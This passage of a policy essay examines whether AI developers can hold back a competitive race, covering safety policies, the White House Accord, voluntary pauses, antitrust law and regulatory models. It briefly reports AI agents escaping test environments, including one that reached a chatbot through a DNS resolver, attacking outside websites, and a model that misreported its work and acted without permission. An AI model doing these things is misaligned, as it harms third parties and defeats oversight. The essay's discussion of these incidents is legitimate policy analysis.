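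Both provisions are based on marginal risk, the harm that a company's release adds to what other releases already make possible. This makes sense for some dangers. Somebody who wants help with a weapon will go to the least guarded model available, so a second poorly guarded model doesn't help that person much. But a model that deceives its users or breaks out of its test environment is dangerous wherever it runs, and a rival's carelessness doesn't reduce that danger.

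OpenAI's third condition also becomes easier to meet as other developers behave worse, because one more lax release adds proportionately less to the total risk. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer without breaking its promise.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and removed its commitment to pause. Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the company's explanation that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mark considers this plain evidence that competition prevents safety, since a company that falls behind may also lose the investors who pay for its next model. He adds that OpenAI responded to the same problem by spending less time on pre-release testing.

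Anthropic also had other reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Tests could show that an early model was too weak to be dangerous, but not whether a model near a threshold had crossed it. The company had already run into this problem in May 2025, when it applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model required them. It also believed that no company could protect its model weights against the most capable states without government help, and governments had moved slowly.

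A California law may also have given Anthropic a reason to promise less. Since January 2026, SB 53 has allowed fines for large developers that break their own published safety policies. Whether the law influenced Anthropic, which had supported it, is unknown.

Competition was probably the decisive reason Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Vague thresholds alone would not have required this, because Anthropic could have redrawn them or acted on suspicion, as it did with Opus 4. It instead kept a narrower promise to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. That promise is as vague as the old one, but the condition about leading the race makes sense only as a response to rivals.

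A less flattering reading is that Anthropic wanted to keep growing and used its competitors as an excuse. Competition would still have played a role, but the remedy would change, because a law that bound its rivals would reassure Anthropic only if it feared being overtaken. If it simply wanted the revenue, it would resist the law as well.

### The White House Accord

The next collective promise followed a summer in which several companies' models had broken into outside systems during tests. On September 29, 2026, six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI on the same day. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for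 Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find.
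3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everybody above and sees that the company acts on them.

The outside auditor improves on the 2023 commitments, which had no checking mechanism. But the auditor reports to the board of the company it audits. The accord creates no regulatory requirement and gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a release. It also sets no limit on speed, so a company could comply with all four layers and still race as hard as before.

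Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the pact "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". The signatories left open turning the measures into law later. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, though antitrust law determines whether competitors may do so.

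Two months is too short to judge whether the companies are keeping to the accord. Even perfect compliance would be weak evidence against the third premise, because the accord requires no sacrifice that a rival could exploit.

### Restraint that no law required

In the same months, however, companies did make sacrifices. OpenAI held something back four times between July and September 2026.

| When | What prompted it | What OpenAI held back |
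|---|---|---|
| Late July | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Training, for two weeks |
| Early August | It could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had critical hacking abilities | Work on Astra, which it paused and slowed |
| September 25 | An agent had escaped its test environment again | Training and use of its most capable models |
| September 28 | GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in safety tests | A release planned for October |

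OpenAI's slowing of Astra, described in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026), is the closest example on record of a safety policy working as written. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework, meaning that with the right tools Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI disclosed this to its own disadvantage and prepared stronger safeguards in response.

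The September pause looks less impressive. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, explains that on September 20 an agent with no permitted internet access sent queries to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI had announced better security for its test environments a month earlier, and Kahn concluded that those improvements were insufficient. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident of its additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again in the future, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

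The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to reconcile with the third premise, because no break-in forced OpenAI to act. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, and its launch was days or weeks away. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

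OpenAI decided not to sell a more capable product that was almost ready, even though its rivals were months away at most. That decision is evidence against the view that competition always defeats restraint. But it may have been ordinary quality control, which competition encourages, because an agent that lies about its work is a bad product and customers would have noticed. OpenAI also lost less than it seems, since it turned to later models that it expected to be more capable still. And Basu notes a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the summer's break-ins, when heeding them would have caused delays and nobody outside was watching.

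In a clearer case, Anthropic decided in late November to postpone pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no particular security incident had prompted the decision. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company wanted the time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The leading laboratories are so close together that six weeks is a substantial part of any lead.

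Anthropic had withdrawn its formal promise to pause nine months before the delay. Evidently a company may hold back without having promised to, and may also change the terms of a promise it has made. But Amodei made the delay public in an essay calling for a speed limit on everyone, and a company campaigning for a law gains credibility by going first. The delay was still real, but it is a doubtful guide to what Anthropic would do if the campaign failed.

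### Does the race to the top work?

Amodei explains such conduct as a race to the top. Besides the pull on recruits and customers, he says, rivals can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them, and detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. He grants that the race to the bottom is "very real" and claims only that the race to the top is a powerful counterweight. He also concedes that a company can do more to raise its rivals' standards when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

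Safety policies at first supported the theory that companies will copy each other's safety measures. Anthropic published one in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months, and sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to have one. Then companies began loosening their policies too. Anthropic added a footnote about careless rivals in October 2024, and OpenAI added its own clause six months later. Recruits and journalists can easily see whether a company has a safety policy, but few of them will read its conditions closely enough to reward a company for keeping them strict.

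Embedded evaluators are a more recent test. Two months after Anthropic committed to admitting them, its main rival, OpenAI, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was letting in four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Amodei would predict this sequence, but the accord, which called for outside evaluators, came in between. OpenAI had also faced months of embarrassing disclosures, some of them from Transluce, which had found that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to hack a US Department of Education website. Anthropic's example may have helped, but nobody can say how much.

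### What the restraint depended on

A company may hold back out of conviction, to protect its reputation, to avoid lawsuits, or to head off regulation. The motive matters because each of these would last under different conditions. If companies behave well mainly because they fear a law, they would soon behave less well once a government relied on their good behavior and stopped considering a law.

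Fear of federal regulation cannot fully explain September. Condon reports that in the same week Trump told reporters the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". But lawmakers were pressing the companies to slow down, and OpenAI's agents had attacked government websites in Australia as well as America, so the company had several governments to placate. It also faced identifiable victims with lawyers. Reputation and liability work well after an intrusion that can be traced to its source, but much less well for dangers that have not yet harmed anyone, which are the kind pacing is supposed to buy time for.

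The recorded cases of restraint were brief where their length has been measured, and most followed an incident or a failed test. They came from the largest developers, which roughly fits Olson's prediction that a small group will make some voluntary effort but too little. After pausing twice, OpenAI called for collective action among the laboratories and government measures that "shift incentives" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary written with AI assistance, reports that the company described its pauses as a competitive disadvantage.

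The companies made all these promises to the public or to governments, and none of the promises gave a rival the right to inspect a company or claim damages if it cheated. Developers have not yet tried enforceable contracts with one another, which would change the payoffs as a law does. This limits how much the record can support the third premise.

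## Does antitrust law stop developers from binding one another?

Developers could replace their promises with a contract that lets each inspect the others and requires any developer that breaks it to pay damages. A court could enforce it like any other commercial agreement. The argument's fourth premise is that antitrust law rules out such a contract, so any binding restraint has to come from the state.

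Antitrust law threatens such a contract in two ways. Customers can sue the developers for signing it, and courts won't enforce an illegal contract. A developer that broke the agreement could therefore defeat its partners' lawsuit by showing that the contract was void.

### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so American courts don't apply the words literally. They judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, without considering the reasons or effects.

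The Supreme Court explained in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that the per se rule covers agreements so likely to harm competition that examining each one isn't worthwhile. The NCAA, which runs American college sports, had limited the number of football games its members could sell to television. The Court did not apply the per se rule, because colleges cannot produce a football season without agreeing on something, but it still struck down the limit under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's effects on competition. Developers would struggle to use the same exception, because companies such as Anthropic and Google can each build a model alone.

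Even under the rule of reason, developers would have to name a benefit that courts accept. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a code of ethics that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that low bids would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the argument was true. It called the defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. Developers who defended a pause by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument.

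The decision leaves some room for cooperation on safety, because courts can still count a benefit that makes competition work better. Developers could defend an agreement to run a common safety test and publish the scores on the ground that it helps buyers compare products. They could not defend an agreement to release nothing until spring that way.

A violation of Section 1 is a felony, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years. Private plaintiffs collect three times their loss. If a court found that a pact to slow down had taken 10% off the value of a $20 monthly subscription, ten million subscribers would have lost $240 million a year between them. The award for one year would be $720 million, and each member of the pact would be liable for all of it.

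European law reaches a similar result through different rules. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements to limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement can be exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the gains, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition. The Commission used this exemption to let washing-machine makers agree to drop their least efficient models.

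A pause would have trouble meeting the first condition, since it is meant to hold back technical progress. The EU's exemption for joint research doesn't fit either. According to the regulation that Felstead (2025) quotes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, joint research is most useful when companies contribute complementary skills or assets, which companies don't do when they pause together.

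### The legal risk of a coordinated pause

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme they called coordinated pausing, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger and resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four versions, the last of which is a legal requirement. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) assesses the antitrust risk of the other three.

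Under voluntary pausing, each developer faces public pressure to pause but decides for itself. The legal risk is low because Section 1 applies to agreements, not to a company acting alone. But this approach depends on the kind of promise that companies have rewritten when their rivals pulled ahead.

A formal agreement, in which the developers sign a contract to pause whenever a model fails, carries the highest antitrust risk. Competitors would be promising each other to supply less, and a court could hold that illegal per se without considering their safety reasons.

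**A shared auditor.** Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this version easier to defend because no developer promises its rivals anything. Its weakness is that one company's failed test still stops another company's work. Separate contracts did not protect the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A cinema chain had sent eight distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked for minimum ticket prices. Each accepted separately, but the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy because each knew that the others had received the request and that the plan needed nearly all of them. Developers who signed with a shared auditor would also know that their rivals had been asked to sign and that the plan needed nearly all of them.

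Felstead's main point is that whatever makes a pause hold also helps a plaintiff to prove an agreement. He lists four such features:

| Feature | Why a pause needs it | What it would prove in court |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Each developer knows what the others will do | The parties agreed, and on these terms |
| Duty to notify | The others learn when to pause | Competitors shared plans for unreleased products |
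| Verification | Cheats get caught | The parties policed their agreement, as cartels do |
| Penalties for defection | Cheating stops paying | Each party gave up its freedom to compete |

The legal risk therefore rises with the strength of the agreement. The legally safest arrangement is a vague understanding that nobody checks, which is also the kind most likely to collapse.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

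On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Their suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, accuses the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of their models. Antitrust plaintiffs usually complain of higher prices, but these subscribers say they paid the same price for a worse product than competition would have delivered (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They want triple damages for a nationwide class of subscribers, and an injunction.

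The plaintiffs' evidence is almost entirely public. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found no internal documents or confidential witnesses in the filing. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September 12 essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace the frontier and committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan. Demis Hassabis called the essay the right path forward. On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

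The plaintiffs also use the companies' caution against them. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs cite as proof that the companies knew the risk. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, and the plaintiffs say this proves intent. If a court accepts this reasoning, a company's public request for permission can be used as evidence against it.

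It is doubtful that all this amounts to an agreement. Musk's three words commit SpaceXAI to nothing, and the step Altman accepted, letting in embedded evaluators, doesn't limit what OpenAI can build or sell. Courts require more than proof that competitors said similar things. *Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs because the distributors in that case also replied separately to a shared invitation, but those distributors then did what it asked. The plaintiffs admit that no effect on products has appeared yet, because the alleged agreement was only days old when they sued, but they argue that it had already changed what the companies would invest in and release.

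The theory that companies can break antitrust law by slowing innovation dates back to at least 1969, when the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled.

The suit could also make restraint riskier for a company that acts alone. OpenAI paused its training a week after the filing, and Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run in November. Each company gave its own reasons, but the plaintiffs can argue that both were carrying out the September agreement.

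By October 3 the plaintiffs had served all four companies and none had responded. Responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the court has scheduled the first case conference for December 23. Even if the companies win, the case might not settle whether an agreement between them would be lawful, because they could win by showing that they never made one.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, takes the danger seriously. He said that AI "could kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements between the companies control safety, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). His clients don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption, only to their coordinating privately without either.

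### Do the companies need an exemption?

Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence", meaning confidence in the companies' safety practices. On that he is probably right, because evaluators and shared tests limit nobody's output. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025, as Felstead (2026) describes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators kept them from testing unreleased ones. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also sees more room for joint safety work under existing law than the argument about a waiver implies.

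An agreed limit on the speed of development is a different matter. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Amodei, by contrast, used the phrase "narrow waiver".

The administration's reaction was hostile. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, responded first. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that three days after Amodei's essay, Ferguson gave his personal opinion that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful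 companies.

Ferguson's charge is stronger against an antitrust exemption combined with a binding law than against the exemption alone. If the leading companies merely agreed to slow down, others would catch up, so the leaders would be safe only if a law also slowed their challengers. Supporters of binding law want to slow challengers too, because restraint fails if someone outside it can race ahead. Both sides expect the law to hold back newcomers, but they disagree about whether safety justifies that. The answer depends on what the law requires. A company with a tenth of Anthropic's computing power could tolerate a limit that applies only to the largest models, but might not survive an expensive licence that every developer needs.

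Antitrust specialists have mostly opposed an exemption too. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked experts of varied politics whether agreements to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities need special protection. Most rejected a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In 1980, for example, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the association that writes the American electrical code and vote to keep plastic conduit out of it.

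Some of the answers support the case for binding law. One expert opposed an exemption because they thought the better policy was "ex ante regulation of AI", meaning rules that apply before any harm occurs. Another warned that *Professional Engineers* arguably bars agencies and courts from weighing safety against competition, and preferred guidance to an exemption because guidance is easier to change than a statute.

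### Ways round the barrier

Developers have several possible routes to lawful coordination, and few of them cover a pause.

| Route | Covers an agreed slowdown? | Protects against private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | If written to | No |
| Business review letter | If the Justice Department approves the plan | No |
| Research-venture law | No | Only by limiting damages |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Possibly | Gives companies a defense |
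| Banks-Schiff bill (not yet law) | Yes, for listed dangers | Gives companies a defense |
| Joint lobbying | No, only the lobbying itself | Yes |

The two antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, with Ferguson dissenting, and in 2026 asked the public what should replace them. The old guidelines would not have helped much with pacing, because their general safety zone covered only collaborations whose members together held at most 20% of the market, and the leading AI companies hold far more.

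A company can instead ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a specific plan. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* criticizes this route for often taking months. That delay is a serious problem when researchers have to warn a rival about a flaw the same day, but it matters less for a pacing agreement, which the companies would take months to negotiate anyway. The greater problem is that neither a letter nor a guideline binds private plaintiffs, so a favorable one would not have prevented *Buist*.

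The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason, and it can limit plaintiffs to recovering their actual loss instead of triple that amount. But it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions tied to a demonstrated danger, for a limited time and with outside review.

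The Defense Production Act, a less familiar option, lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors that serve national defense. Officials must first find a threat that justifies the agreement, and the attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Officials supervise the meetings, and companies that keep to the approved plan gain a defense against antitrust claims. In 2020 the government used this power to let medical equipment suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Congress meant it mainly to help the country produce what it needs in an emergency, so using it for a plan to produce less would be new. Such a plan would also need the support of a president who has called the case for pacing AI development a conspiracy.

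Trump's signature on the White House Accord is no substitute for antitrust immunity authorized by Congress. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up gasoline prices argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court answered that Congress had specified how companies could obtain immunity, and that informal approval from officials was not enough.

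On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act with two members of the House. It follows a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability, but it would also protect agreements to delay developing or releasing AI. The delay would have to address one of six listed risks, which include help with biological or chemical weapons and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or shut down an AI system.

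To be protected, companies would have to notify the Justice Department before acting, and in court they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely to address a listed risk. Just Security, whose contributors advised the bill's sponsors, considers abuse highly unlikely under these conditions.

The word "exclusive" could cause trouble for pacing, because a plaintiff would quote Amodei's remark about not sacrificing commercial advantage as evidence of a second purpose. The list of risks is also narrower than the case for pacing. It would cover a delay to stop a model from hacking power stations, but probably not one meant to give workers time to adapt. By mid-September, senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

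Companies can also lobby together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to joint efforts to influence legislation, even when the lobbyists want to hurt their competitors. Twenty-four railroads had campaigned for laws against the trucking industry. The steel companies that packed the electrical-code meeting did not get the same protection because they were influencing a private association. Developers can therefore jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development, but they cannot agree among themselves to follow that limit before Congress enacts it.

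### Why obeying a statute is not a conspiracy

A statute requiring every frontier developer to stop at a given capability would remove most of the antitrust difficulty. A Section 1 violation requires an agreement, and a company that stops to comply with the statute has not agreed to anything with its rivals, since it would have to stop even if they all ignored the rule.

Landlords in Berkeley, California, tested this reasoning when they challenged the city's rent control as price-fixing. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected their claim, holding that a restraint the government imposes does not become a conspiracy simply because people obey it. The landlords all charged controlled rents, as a cartel might, but they did so because the city required it.

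The protection is weaker if the companies write the rule themselves. California required wine producers to set resale prices and made dealers follow them, without reviewing whether the prices were reasonable. The Supreme Court struck the system down in 1980 because the state was enforcing private price-fixing. A state law that let AI developers choose their own limit on the speed of development and then gave it legal force would be open to the same challenge. Congress could avoid the problem by making an exception to federal antitrust law.

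### What an exemption would leave unsolved

Antitrust law is a real obstacle to cooperation among developers, even when they have little reason to cheat. Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation. The American companies all lose by this and have little to gain from leaving each other exposed. Yet Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had not even discussed how to counter distillation, because of antitrust concerns. He has a reason to stress the problem, since his members would benefit from an exemption, but competition among them does not explain why they hadn't discussed it.

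The premise is therefore largely true of a formal pause but mostly false of shared testing. It also supports the argument less than its place among the six premises suggests. Congress created the obstacle and could remove it, without forcing any company to slow down, by passing something like the Banks-Schiff bill. The companies could then sign contracts, and the question would be whether those contracts were enough.

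Contracts between developers might remove much of the incentive to race. In the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, a developer that races while its rival paces gets 5 instead of 4. If a contract made it pay 2 in damages, it would get only 3, so it would do better to pace, provided that inspectors would catch it and a court would collect in time. The contract could also be written to take effect only once every developer had signed. A developer that refused would then gain no head start, because nobody would pace. It would get 2, the payoff when all race, instead of the 4 it could have had by signing.

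A contract among developers works as long as every developer that matters would rather they all pace development than all race. A developer that prefers to race will refuse to sign, either because it thinks the danger is small or because it is behind and the contract would keep it there. The others must then pace without it or race. The contract also doesn't bind companies founded after it is signed. An antitrust exemption does nothing about a developer that wants to race, because it permits companies to sign but doesn't require them to.

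The case for binding law depends on some developers staying out of a voluntary agreement even when antitrust law allows them to join. Antitrust law can't show whether such developers exist, but the membership of the Frontier Model Forum gives some indication. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are members. SpaceXAI is not, although nothing in antitrust law prevents it from joining.

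## Could anything short of a law on everyone work?

If Congress lifted the antitrust barrier, the companies could try several arrangements short of a law on all of them. The collective-action argument implies that none would hold the race back. Four have serious supporters: self-government like that of some fishing and farming communities, an industry regulator that every company must join, liability for damage, and contracts that take effect once enough rivals have signed.

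### Self-government

Hardin thought only private ownership or the state could save a shared pasture. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern replied in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (2003) that many groups, including herders, have written and enforced their own rules. They counted hundreds of documented cases in which such rules sustained a resource for a long time, along with many failures.

Elinor Ostrom's laboratory experiments show how rules that a group chooses for itself can work. Eight players invested tokens in a shared resource that paid less the more they used it. When they could not talk, they overused it even more than a theory of pure self-interest predicts. Players who could talk and chose to set up their own system of fines earned 90% of the best possible total, after paying the fines. But the experimenters collected those fines, and AI companies have nobody to do that.

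Outside the laboratory, Ostrom found eight broad features that lasting communities tended to share and failed ones lacked, but no specific rule that explained why some lasted. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists the eight features. The AI industry has none of them in full.

| Feature | Does the AI industry have it? |
|---|---|
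| Clear limits on who may use the resource, and on how much there is | Partly. The leading developers are easy to name, but they can't keep newcomers out, and nobody knows how much capability is safe |
| Rules that match each user's costs to its benefits | No. The companies haven't agreed who should hold back by how much |
| Users help to change the rules | Partly, among members of the Frontier Model Forum |
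| Monitors who answer to the users | Barely. Some companies admit evaluators, who don't answer to rivals |
| Penalties that start small and grow | No |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | No |
| Freedom from government challenge when users organize | Doubtful, because of antitrust law |
| Several connected layers of governance | Partly. Company policies, state laws and the White House Accord exist side by side |

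The companies could agree by contract to some of what is missing, such as penalties and an arbitrator. Other gaps are harder to fill. Dietz and colleagues say that self-government is easier when monitoring is easy, conditions change at a moderate pace, users meet often, outsiders are easy to exclude, and users support enforcement. They note that trees are easier to monitor than fish. An unreleased model on a company's own servers is harder to monitor than either, and AI changes much faster than a forest. On the other hand, the heads of the leading developers know one another.

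So far, self-government has led companies to share information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange warnings about ways to defeat a model's safeguards, attempts to attack models, and dangerous capabilities, according to its *Progress Update*. The arrangement is voluntary, and the Forum plans to extend it to companies that aren't members. A developer loses little by warning a rival about a common attacker, so this cooperation is weak evidence that the same companies would agree to slow down.

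Research in Ostrom's tradition also gives supporters of law a reason for caution. In a field experiment in Colombia, villagers decided how much to take from a forest. Some could talk to one another but had no rule. Others had a rule that set the ideal amount, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection in each round and a penalty for taking more. The villagers with the rule took more than those who could talk. A law that the state rarely enforces can therefore do worse than no law, if it replaces a sense of obligation with a small risk of a fine.

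### An industry regulator that everyone must join

American stockbrokers police one another under government supervision. Their regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), is a private body that writes rules for brokers, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or ban them. Every brokerage firm must belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. Those appeals can go on to a federal court.

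Thomas (2026) proposes the same structure for AI in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every developer above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join the Frontier Model Forum, which would become the regulator. Each company would have a seat on the board beside independent directors. If a model scored above a set level on a test of its ability to help with biological weapons, its developer would have to pass further tests before releasing it. The Forum could suspend a model released without passing those tests, and the agency could sue if the Forum did nothing.

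The attraction of a self-regulatory body like FINRA is speed and expertise. FINRA can put minor rule changes into effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes often take a few months. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, so an AI regulator funded the same way could offer salaries that a government agency can't. Because Congress set up the system by statute, members can also agree on common standards without breaking antitrust law.

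In July 2026, Demis Hassabis called for a US-led body, modeled on FINRA, to vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described similar plans under consideration in the Trump administration. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the two sides could soon converge, but the accord they signed in September did not create such a body.

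Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, draws on the history of finance to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, is more distrustful of government and wants independent standard-setters and auditors instead of a regulator under White House control.

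Thomas concedes that industry capture is a real danger. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI regulator might have a dozen, each with great political influence. In one finance scandal, researchers found in 1994 that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their margins wide, and the SEC later required more outsiders on the governing boards. Thomas replies that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000, and that compliance costs would hardly deter newcomers when a frontier model already costs billions.

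There is also a constitutional problem, which Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas discusses in a paper summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't hand government power to a private body that no public authority controls. Thomas would therefore give the agency the final word on rules and penalties.

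Even if this arrangement worked well, it would not refute the claim that only a binding law on everyone can work, because compulsory membership is itself a binding law. The arrangement changes who writes the rules. A majority of the board could also bind a developer that would have refused to sign, which a contract cannot do.

### Making developers pay for the damage

Courts already make companies compensate people they harm, and a company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful. This works only up to the amount the company can pay.

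Suppose a developer has $100 billion, and a precaution costing $5 billion would cut the chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. The precaution saves society $20 billion on average, four times its cost. But in a catastrophe the developer would lose only the $100 billion it has, so the precaution saves it only $1 billion on average, and it won't spend $5 billion on that. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and raising the damages it owes to $10 trillion would not change its decision.

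Liability does little to slow a race for the same reason. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race when the risk is low enough, even though a disaster would end their profits for good. A lawsuit can't take more from a firm that has lost everything. Liability does more to deter harms that a company would survive, such as a break-in at a customer's network.

One remedy is to make companies pay before a catastrophe, while they still have money. Courts could award punitive damages for near misses, meaning accidents that could easily have been much worse. Thomas objects that someone must first define a near miss, and that legislation and court precedent move too slowly to keep the definition current.

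Compulsory insurance would also bring the cost forward. A developer would pay a premium every year, and an insurer that expected to pay for a disaster would charge careless developers more. But insurers would have to cover the loss and judge the risk, and Thomas's examples suggest that they could do neither. The pool of private nuclear insurers in the United States offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft, and the government provides further cover above that. In the $2 trillion example, such a policy would pay for one four-thousandth of the damage. Cyber insurers struggled for decades because data about their customers' security was secret and soon out of date. In recent years they have reduced risk mainly by insisting on basic measures such as prompt software updates. This improves security at the worst companies but gives insurers little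 idea of what to require from a frontier developer.

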